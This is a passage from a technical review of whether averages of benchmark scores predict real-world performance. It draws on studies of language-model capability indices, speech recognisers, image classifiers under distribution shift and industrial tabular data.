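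The difficulties have to be estimated from models tested on both benchmarks. A third model that scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one, for example, is evidence of how far apart their difficulties are. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

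Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the size of the unit is too. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New data can change a model's value even if nobody has retested it.

Benchmarks differ in influence under this method, even though nobody sets their weights by hand. The curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so scores in those ranges provide little information about capability. A benchmark that almost every model has mastered therefore hardly affects the order of the top models.

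The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, and that every benchmark follows the same S-curve apart from its position and slope. It also assumes that the available scores are representative. If developers publish only their flattering results, the fit will overestimate their models. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and adding results from independent leaderboards.

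*Balance of Benchmarks* applies similar curves to an even emptier table, which contains developers' scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks but has only 10.3% of its cells filled. With equal weights, using the full pool of benchmarks instead of a set of ten raised the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84. In a similar comparison without the 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting test settings, the gain was only 0.02 and no longer statistically significant. The held-out rankings came from other benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the gain extends to anyone's target data.

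The paper also tested the effect of repeating a benchmark. Adding four exact copies of one benchmark supplies no new information, but it moved models by an average of 5.9 places in a simple average of standardised scores and 1.9 places in the curve-based method with equal weights. Making benchmarks with similar descriptions share their weight cut the average shift to 0.6 places.

Missing scores can distort the weights under such a rule. If five identical benchmarks share one unit of weight and a model has a score on only one of them, the skill they measure gets a fifth of its intended weight for that model. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, models moved by 0.76 places on average under the sharing rule, slightly more than under equal weights (0.68). Dividing the weight separately for each model, among the benchmarks it has scores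 on, reduced the movement to 0.15 places. These rules made the rankings steadier but did not clearly improve their predictions of held-out benchmarks.

### Scores without natural units

The underlying reason the averages disagree is that a benchmark score has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics test on which one person gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four. The first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. The same gap in scores can reflect a small or a large gap in skill, depending on which questions the examiner picked.

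Lewis argues that the S-curve doesn't solve this, because the curve's assumed shape determines the gaps between models. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is worth one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% is worth two. Other shapes can fit the data just as well but would give different gaps. *General capability* adds that if each benchmark may have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Epoch AI, however, describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis reports that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order on it, so the dispute matters little for the broad picture.

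Lewis is fairly comfortable with using a benchmark to rank models, since stretching the scale doesn't change which model is ahead. That is true of a single benchmark but not of an average of several. Taking logarithms kept A ahead of B on the easy benchmark and behind on the hard one, but it reversed their overall order. An average adds up the gaps between models, so gaps on different benchmarks must be comparable even if the user only wants a ranking.

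Adding benchmarks won't cancel distortions they share. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* estimates that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend provide about as much evidence as perhaps three independent ones. It is less critical of measures that have units of their own, such as how much faster people work with a model's help or how much profit an AI agent makes.

A buyer can often supply such a unit by assigning a cost to errors. If A and B will handle equal amounts of easy and hard material and every error costs the same, B is cheaper. A becomes cheaper if an error on easy material costs more than 1.5 times as much as one on hard material, or if all errors cost the same but easy material makes up more than 60% of the work.

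## Speech recognition: one test set, many test sets and in-house recordings

Likhomanenko and colleagues trained several speech recognisers, averaged each one's word error rate over public benchmarks, and compared the averages with results on recordings from their own company. They did not report how well the plain average predicted those results, but this can be calculated from their tables.

### Seven models

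All seven models had the same design, a Transformer (a standard type of neural network) with 270 million adjustable parameters. Five of them learned from one public dataset each:

- Wall Street Journal (WSJ), in which people read newspaper text aloud
- TED-LIUM, recordings of TED talks
- Common Voice, in which volunteers read text from Wikipedia on their own equipment
- LibriSpeech, taken from audiobooks
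- Switchboard and Fisher, two collections of telephone conversations

The researchers trained a sixth model, the joint model, on all five together. They made the seventh by training the joint model further on the same recordings, with background sounds mixed into some and echo added to others.

The target data were about 75 hours of public social media videos, which Facebook had transcribed and sorted into clean, noisy and extreme. None of the seven models had trained on these videos. The table gives the unweighted mean of the error rates for the three categories, which is also the figure the researchers tried to predict. The public average gives each of the five sources equal weight.

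| Training data | Hours of training audio | Average WER on public benchmarks | WER on in-house video |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ | 82 | 50.4% | 73.2% |
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| Common Voice | 693 | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 17.4% | 38.8% |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 2,300 | 20.6% | 35.8% |
| All five (joint) | about 4,500 | 6.6% | 23.8% |
| All five, with added noise | about 4,500 | about 7% | 23.3% |

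These results are for the recognisers alone. Engineers often add a separate language model, which favours likely sequences of words, and the paper also reports results with several such models.

### How one benchmark misleads

On the WSJ test set, the Common Voice model had an error rate of 9.7% and the telephone model 9.5%, so anyone who tested only on WSJ would have considered them about equally accurate. On the videos, the Common Voice model got about 70% of the words wrong and the telephone model about 36%.

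The WSJ test is 42 minutes of people reading newspaper sentences, and it is too easy to show how much these models differ. The five single-dataset models all had error rates between 7.9% and 11.7% on it, but between 33% and 73% on the videos.

Common Voice's own test set would have misled a buyer even more. The Common Voice model had an error rate of 15.4% there and the telephone model 50.7%, so the buyer would have picked the Common Voice model, which makes twice as many errors on the videos.

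The two models' average error rates do differ, at 31.2% and 20.6%. The telephone model made far fewer errors on talks (12.4% against 47.0%) and audiobooks (21.5% against 37.7%). Neither model had trained on talks or audiobooks.

### The regressions and the plain average

For each public test set, Likhomanenko and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict error rates on the videos from error rates on that set. TED-LIUM was the best predictor, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice was the worst, with 0.2.

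They then used regression to predict the video results from all the test sets at once. LibriSpeech and the telephone data have two test sets each, so the regression had seven weights but only six models to fit. The fit was perfect (r² = 1), as it would have been for almost any numbers. A second regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, gave an r² between 0.975 and 0.999. Only TED-LIUM kept a substantial positive weight. Six models are still very few for choosing among seven test sets, and the paper says a larger study would give a more robust conclusion.

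The paper's main claim, however, is about the average. Recalculating from its tables for the seven models without a language model gives an r² of about 0.87 for the plain average and about 0.96 for TED-LIUM alone, so the average wasn't the best predictor available. It was still a safe choice for someone with no results on the videos, who couldn't have known to rely on TED-LIUM and could as easily have picked Common Voice.

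The average also put 18 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the right order, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.86. All three mistakes involve models whose averages were at most 3.2 points apart:

- The LibriSpeech model had a better average than the TED-LIUM model but did worse on the videos.
- It also had a better average than the telephone model but did worse on the videos.
- The joint model had a slightly better average than its noise-trained version but did slightly worse on the videos.

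The selection loss is how much worse the model chosen by the proxy does on the target data than the best available model. Someone choosing among all seven models by their averages would have picked the joint model, with a selection loss of half a point. If only the five single-dataset models had been available, they would have picked the LibriSpeech model and lost 5.4 points.

The size of the mistake depends on the videos. The LibriSpeech model was marginally ahead of the telephone model on the clean ones (28.5% against 28.8%), as the average predicts, but well behind on the extreme ones (50.3% against 44.7%). On CHiME-6, a set of noisy dinner-party recordings, the TED-LIUM and telephone models were again the best of the five single-dataset models, although the LibriSpeech model had the best public average.

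### The effect of a single benchmark

The Common Voice test set accounts for much of the mismatch between the models' average error rates and their error rates on the videos. The other single-dataset models had error rates from 30% to 78% on this test set, while the Common Voice model, which had trained on similar recordings, had 15.4%. This low score reduced the Common Voice model's average without making it better at transcribing videos. A straight line fitted to all seven models predicts that it would have an error rate of about 54% on the videos, 16 points below its actual rate.

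For the six models without added noise, leaving Common Voice out of the average raises r² from 0.84 to 0.97. Either way, two of the 15 pairs of models are ranked in the wrong order, because the change mainly corrects the position of one very poor model. Identifying Common Voice as the benchmark to drop also requires results on the videos.

An earlier version of the paper shows how unstable such choices are with so few models. In that version, the Common Voice model's error rate on the videos was about 46% instead of 70%. The best single predictor was Switchboard, with an r² of 0.8, and the worst was WSJ, with 0.5. The researchers recommended reporting results on at least Switchboard, Common Voice and TED-LIUM. The final version still recommends several public datasets but names only TED-LIUM as a minimum.

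### Order and level

The averages poorly predicted how many errors the models would make on the videos. The joint model's average error rate was 6.6%, but its error rate on the videos was 23.8%. Adding the same correction to every model's average would not have solved this, because the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for the TED-LIUM model to 39 for the Common Voice model.

Most of the joint model's errors on the videos come from the difficulty of the material. The researchers trained another model of the same design on 5,000 hours of Facebook's own videos, and it still got 20.5% of the words wrong. The joint model also reached 20.5% after further training on one hour of transcribed video, and 19.2% after ten hours. A company in this position might gain more from transcribing an hour of its own recordings than from searching for a model with a slightly better average.

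### How far the result supports the claim

Likhomanenko and colleagues base a claim about real-world data in general on one model design and one company's videos, and their models ranged from excellent to nearly useless. In all 17 pairs of models whose averages differed by more than ten points, the model with the better average also did better on the videos. This was true of only one of the four closer pairs. Four pairs are too few to prove much, but range restriction would lead one to expect this result. Buyers today face much closer choices. In the results of Srivastav and colleagues, the averages of the ten best systems are less than a point apart.

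The joint model may also have succeeded because it trained on far more audio, and more varied audio, than most of the others, which probably improved both its average and its results on the videos. The experiment shows that varied training data help in both places, but not that lowering the average by some other means, such as tuning a model to the benchmarks' transcription habits, would bring the same gain on videos. This has since become a practical concern. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) finds such tuning common among the top-scoring models on two public benchmarks, and *Voice of India* (2026) reports that public benchmarks can overestimate performance on real telephone speech.

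Adding a language model hardly affects the result. For the six models without added noise, r² is still 0.84, and one of the 15 pairs is out of order instead of two.

### Systems of different designs

In *ASR4REAL*, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021) tested ten recognisers of several designs, including Google's commercial system and three models that Likhomanenko and colleagues had released. They computed a word error rate for each speaker and reported the median. Two of their test sets contain casual conversation, Buckeye with students and CORAAL with African American speakers from varied social backgrounds.

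| System | LibriSpeech (clean) | Buckeye | CORAAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest wav2vec 2.0 model, all training data | 2.2% | 34.5% | 81.4% |
| Largest model from Likhomanenko and colleagues | 3.2% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Google | 6.9% | 21.9% | 58.1% |

The first system in the table, a model trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, did best of the ten on LibriSpeech. Google's system did worst on LibriSpeech but best on Buckeye.

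*ASR4REAL* doesn't average its results, but we can use its tables to test the claim again. Across the ten systems, LibriSpeech alone has a rank correlation of about −0.3 with Buckeye, so systems that did better on LibriSpeech tended to do worse on Buckeye. The study's other non-conversational test sets are two of English read in various accents and one of European Parliament speeches. The unweighted mean of these three and LibriSpeech has a rank correlation of about 0.76 with Buckeye, even though none of the four contains casual conversation.

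In one respect, this supports averaging better than the Facebook videos do, because the systems come from different developers and differ in design. The r² is lower, however, at a little under 0.6. The largest model from Likhomanenko and colleagues ranks first on the average and Google's system ranks fourth or better, but Google's system leads by 5.5 points on Buckeye.

The system with the lower average error does better on CORAAL, by 21 points. Both test sets consist of conversation, so a buyer who knew only that the recordings would be "conversational" couldn't have said which system was better.

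*ASR4REAL* also reports a change that lowered errors on read speech but raised them on conversation. Adding a language model built from web text to the largest model from Likhomanenko and colleagues cut its error rate on one set of accented read speech from 8.3% to 6.5%. With the same settings, its error rate rose from 24.9% to 27.4% on Buckeye and from 33.5% to 36.7% on CORAAL. Riviere and colleagues suspect that standard language models don't suit spontaneous speech. The change would have improved an average made up mostly of read speech.

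### A tie on LibriSpeech

The best-known example of two models that tie on one benchmark and differ on all the others comes from OpenAI. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. They tested it zero-shot, meaning without training it on each benchmark's own training recordings. They compared it with the LibriSpeech-trained model whose score on the clean LibriSpeech test was closest to Whisper's.

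| Test set | LibriSpeech-trained model (wav2vec 2.0) | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED-LIUM | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Mean of the 13 other test sets | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Ranking models by their LibriSpeech scores could even put them in the wrong order. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 6.7% on the clean test, more than twice that of the model in the table, but it roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets.

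Radford and colleagues attribute this to differences in training. A model trained on LibriSpeech is tested on more of the same kind of recording, so its score reflects how well it has learned that material. Whisper's score reflects how well it transcribes material it wasn't specifically trained on, which is closer to what a customer needs. The Common Voice model's good result on its own test set has the same explanation.

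The advantage also depended on the noise level. With hardly any background noise, many LibriSpeech-trained models beat Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings. When the researchers mixed in the sound of a crowded pub at a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, all of them did worse than Whisper.

Some of Whisper's lead may come from the scoring. Before counting errors, the researchers standardised spelling and formatting with rules they had developed by looking for harmless differences that were counted as Whisper's errors. These rules cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets, and the researchers warn that they might favour Whisper's style. The rules seem unlikely to explain a gap of 29.3% to 12.8%, since they were applied to both models. The comparison shows that many benchmarks can reveal a difference that one misses. But the 13 other test sets are also all public benchmarks, so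 the comparison can't show how closely their average follows real-world performance.

*ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022) is a benchmark that evaluates a single system across a broad set of speech datasets, without tuning it separately for each. An average of scores from separately tuned versions wouldn't measure the performance of any system a customer could use, because a customer gets one version and doesn't know in advance which dataset their recordings will resemble.

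### Real telephone conversations

In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues tested three commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations, totalling 2.2 hours of speech, and on two public sets of telephone calls, Switchboard and CallHome. The last column is the plain mean of the two public scores, a figure the paper doesn't calculate.

| System | Call centre | Switchboard | CallHome | Mean of the public sets |
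|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 11.5% | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.9% | 13.0% |

Szymański and colleagues conclude that people grossly overestimate the accuracy of speech recognition, and others soon made similar comparisons between benchmark and real-world results. *Earnings-21* (2021), which introduced a public test set of company earnings calls, compared the best word error rate on LibriSpeech, around 1.4%, with the 15 to 20% of commercial systems on users' own recordings.

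That contrast is between different systems as well as different recordings. The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, roughly half those of the three commercial systems on the same calls. Researchers usually gave their systems recordings already cut into stretches of speech, along with a language model fitted to the benchmark. The commercial systems received five-minute chunks, had to find the speech themselves, and used general-purpose language models. Under these more realistic conditions, their error rates on CallHome and on the call-centre recordings differed by at most 0.7 percentage points. Much of the apparent gap between benchmark and real-world performance therefore came from comparing research systems tested under favourable conditions with commercial products tested under ordinary ones.

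The mean error on the two public sets also puts the three systems in the same order as the call-centre recordings do, whereas Switchboard alone swaps systems 1 and 2. With only three systems, the agreement could easily be luck. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because legal constraints kept the researchers from releasing the recordings or naming the systems.

The calls came from five lines of business. The three systems ranked in the same order in all five, but their error rates varied. System 3 got 13.7% of the words wrong in one set of insurance calls and 21.0% in calls about travel bookings, which contain more dates, prices and names.

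## Images and tables: new test sets and datasets from real applications

The speech studies that compared results on different sets of recordings used a handful of systems. Researchers have made similar comparisons with hundreds or thousands of models for image classification, in which a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most of these comparisons tested whether a single benchmark, not an average of several, predicts results on new data. Some researchers rebuilt an old test set from new images, and others tested models on images collected for a practical purpose. These studies report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate.

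### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, developers had spent nearly ten years tuning image classifiers on the same test images. If they had fitted their models to the peculiarities of those images, part of the newest models' lead would disappear on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories.

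The researchers copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers did the sorting that paid students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. Online workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked out those that showed the category in question. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images.

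On new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models changed little in either case. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
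| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Picking the top model on the old images would have led to a selection loss of less than a tenth of a point on the new ones. But for someone who needed 80% accuracy, at least four models were good enough on the old images and none were on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from small differences in how people chose the images. Chance doesn't explain it, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point either way. Fitting to the old test images is also an unlikely cause, since the more accurate models lost less than the others, though Recht and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a kind of fitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. To test their explanation, they built three versions of the new ImageNet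 set from the same Flickr candidates, removing wrongly labelled images by hand. The versions differed in how many workers had picked each image as an example of its category.

| Version of the new test set | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy from the old images |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
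| Images picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of version changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate neural networks developed after AlexNet, the oldest network in the comparison. A user who reads only the final score cannot tell which version the benchmark's makers chose.

### The straight line between old and new accuracy

If each model is a point on a plot of old against new accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10, the line is

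new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

and on ImageNet it is 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. A gain of one point on the old CIFAR-10 images therefore goes with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones.

The fit is even better on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a line. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ converts a probit value back into a probability. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

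accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set has a different μ and σ, but each classifier's skill s is the same. On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of s, so the two accuracies are also linearly related to each other.

Suppose the new images are harder than the old ones but vary as much in difficulty, so that every classifier's accuracy falls by half a unit on the probit scale.

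| Old accuracy | Old probit value | New probit value | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| 93.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 9.2 points |
| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 points |

The weakest classifier loses the most, as it did on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation. It amounts to assuming that classifiers differ only in their general component. If that were so, any large enough test set would rank them correctly.

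### New regions, cameras and hospitals

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same line under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on held-out images from the training source and on images from elsewhere. Some of the data came from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test images come from different places or times than the training images. The r² values are for accuracies on the probit scale.

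| Training data | New test data | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Matching categories taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
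| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The linear trend did not hold on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of breast tissue in which the model decides whether a sample contains tumour. The new test samples came from a hospital not in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

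It is hard to predict which changes to the test pictures will weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original pictures and their accuracy on the altered ones. Adding artificial fog to the CIFAR-10 test pictures left r² at 0.99, but adding random noise to each pixel reduced it to 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, r² rose to 0.93.

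The line can also depend on a model's training data. Models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 images without further training followed a different line from models trained on CIFAR-10, and lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set. Two models on different lines can score the same on the old test set and very differently on the new one, as happened in speech recognition with Whisper and a model trained on LibriSpeech.

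### How a misleading feature reverses the relation

Sometimes the models that do better on the benchmark do worse in the new setting. Suppose several models diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The hospitals that supplied the benchmark use a portable machine for their sickest patients, and it leaves a mark in the corner of the image. Going by the mark alone gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time at those hospitals, while going by the lungs gives it 80% of the time at any hospital. A new hospital uses its portable machine for all kinds of patients, so going by the mark gives the right diagnosis only 60% of the time there.

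If a model classifies a randomly chosen fraction w of cases by the mark and the rest by the lungs, its accuracy will be 80 + 10w percent on the benchmark and 80 − 20w percent at the new hospital.

| Share of cases decided by the mark | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |

The benchmark ranks the three models in the reverse of their order at the new hospital. The mark is still more reliable than chance there, but the order reverses whenever the mark is less reliable than the lungs. Averaging over ten benchmarks wouldn't help if all ten came from hospitals that use the portable machine in the same way.

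Real models also differ in how well they read the lungs, and those that read them better do better at both hospitals. The overall relation between benchmark score and results at the new hospital can be positive or negative, depending on which difference is larger. It may be positive across very unequal models, even though it is negative among versions of one model.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a reversal can occur even in simple linear regression, and reports one in the tissue samples of Camelyon17. The researchers took ten copies of a neural network that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and retrained the last layer of each copy a hundred times, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the versions with higher accuracy on the familiar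 hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten copies together and included only the versions with ten passes. They think earlier studies missed it for similar reasons.

The reversal was clearest among extra models that Teney and colleagues had deliberately trained to rely on different features, and few buyers will be offered such models. But the team also found reversals, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets with well-known training methods. They say it is hard to estimate how common the problem is. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the relation negative, so misleading features aren't the only cause.

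### Reversals inside a pooled test set

Models with higher accuracy on familiar data can also do better on a new test set as a whole, yet do worse on a subset containing most of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimisation program to search the new test data for subsets with this reversed relation.

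In one case, models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the first four collections and their accuracy on the fifth was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

Two invented models show how the minority of images can decide the overall result. Model A is the more accurate on familiar data.

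| | Three quarters of the new images | The other quarter | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% | 75.0% |
| Model B | 74% | 60% | 70.5% |

Model B is better on most of the images, but model A's large lead on the rest puts it ahead overall.

The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained about half of the examples in a test of toxic online comments, about a quarter in a test of wildlife photographs, and only 6% in a test of sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlations on others. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. In the X-ray data, the models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining and with an enlarged area around the heart.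 The pooled result could mislead a clinic that mainly sees such patients.

Since the program searched for reversals, the size of a subset doesn't tell us how likely a user's own data are to show one. Models that match pictures with text descriptions, and that had no special training for these tasks, also showed positive correlations on the same subsets (0.62 or higher), though their training data may have included the public images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that pooling "often" produces the straight line, but in the conference version they wrote more cautiously that it "can".

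Miller and colleagues' earlier finding still holds in these experiments: across a whole test set, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data usually rise together. The correlations were 0.89 for the wildlife photographs and 0.81 for the sketches. But researchers had also inferred from this straight-line relationship that misleading features rarely do harm, and that conclusion no longer follows.

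### Image datasets from practical applications

In the studies so far, researchers applied finished models to new data, but engineers often train an existing model further on their own images before using it. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, did this with 19 neural networks, from AlexNet of 2012 to designs of 2022, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. They carefully tuned each network on six datasets that experts had compiled for particular applications. Four of the datasets came from Kaggle, a website where organisations run prize competitions to solve practical problems.

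When all 19 models were included, ImageNet accuracy seemed to predict the results well. Among the models above 70%, it predicted very little.

| Dataset and task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy, models above 70% | Expected gain from ten more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas, proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| Caltech Camera Traps, animal species | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
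| SIIM-ISIC, skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 points |
| Cassava leaves, plant diseases | 0.12 | 0.2 points |
| APTOS, eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 points |
| EuroSAT, land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 points |

Range restriction would lower the correlations in the middle column, but it wouldn't by itself flatten the slopes in the last one. A company that diagnoses cassava diseases could replace its model with one ten points better on ImageNet and see almost no improvement in its diagnoses. The competition winner's results on cassava are consistent with this. EfficientNet, MobileNet and a vision transformer have quite different designs, but they scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%.

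On the satellite images, most models already had over 99% accuracy, so there was little left to gain. The eye images left plenty of room for improvement, and larger images, more training data and varied distortions of the training images raised the models' scores by at least three points out of 100. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 89.6 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 89.0, while the competition's winners reached 93.6. On the skin images, the models followed their ImageNet order more closely in plain accuracy than in the competition's own measure, which reflects how well a model ranks malignant above benign cases.

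An earlier study co-authored by Kornblith had found that ImageNet accuracy predicted results on 12 other datasets very well. Fang and colleagues found that all 12, like ImageNet, consisted of pictures gathered from the web, unlike images from microscopes and eye cameras. An average over such datasets would have looked reliable without testing models on those other kinds of images.

The same study contains some of the best evidence in favour of averaging. For each of the six practical datasets, Fang and colleagues tested how well ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other five datasets predicted a model's performance. The average had the higher rank correlation on four of the six. It also added information that ImageNet accuracy did not contain on every dataset except the nearly solved satellite images. They suggest using this average as a benchmark. Models that handled one unfamiliar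 kind of image well tended to handle others well too, even though the datasets cover subjects as different as cassava leaves and human proteins. However, the study compared the average with only one web benchmark, so it doesn't show how an average over several web benchmarks would have done.

### Tables from industry

Much practical machine learning uses tables, in which each row might be a loan application and each column a fact about the applicant. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from the usual benchmarks and found that they differ from industrial data in two ways. Most have fewer than 60 columns, but companies often collect hundreds. Researchers also usually split the rows into training and test data at random, whereas a company trains on past data and predicts the future. With a random split, a model that forecasts delivery times may learn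 from orders placed on the same evening as those in the test. Of the datasets without other faults, 53 could plausibly change over time, but only 15 record when each row was collected.

TabReD contains eight datasets from Kaggle competitions and a large technology company, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, cooking times and grocery deliveries. The median number of columns is 261. The test rows always date from after the training rows. Rubachev and colleagues compared methods by their average rank over the eight datasets.

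| Method | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Several simple neural networks combined, with an added encoding of numbers | 2.4 |
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 2.9 |
| One simple neural network with the added encoding | 3.8 |
| One simple neural network | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA, which looks up similar training rows | 5.6 |
| TabR, which also looks up similar training rows | 6.0 |

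On an earlier collection of public datasets, the two methods that look up similar rows clearly outperformed the simple neural network on average, as did two longer training procedures that use altered copies of the data. On TabReD, all four had worse average ranks than the simple network. Combining several networks and adding the number encoding helped on both collections, so part of the progress on the old benchmarks carried over. The ranks varied considerably between datasets, so small differences in the table mean little.

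Rubachev and colleagues isolated the effect of time by splitting the same datasets both by date and at random, keeping the amounts of training and test data equal. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller when the test rows came later than when they were chosen at random. TabR beat the simple network on cooking times and insurance under random splits, but not in the main comparison, which used later rows. The researchers suspect that old rows become less useful for prediction as conditions change, and that hundreds of overlapping or irrelevant columns make it harder to find similar rows. They haven't tested these explanations separately. TabReD leaves out medicine and science, so its ranking of models may be no more useful to a hospital than the rankings from older benchmarks.

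### Small gains and simple methods

The statistician David Hand predicted such problems well before these experiments. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argued that simple methods capture most of what is predictable, so later methods can add only small improvements. Once a classifier is in use, the population changes, the definitions of the classes may be uncertain, and some mistakes are more serious than others. Hand thought these uncertainties often outweigh the small differences measured on benchmarks. Published comparisons can also favour whichever method the researcher knows best.

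As evidence, Hand took ten randomly selected datasets and compared the best published result on each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a very old method that separates classes with straight boundaries. The table shows the error rates on four of these datasets.

| Dataset | Always guessing the commonest class | Linear method | Best published method | Share of the possible gain achieved by the linear method |
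|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| House votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% |
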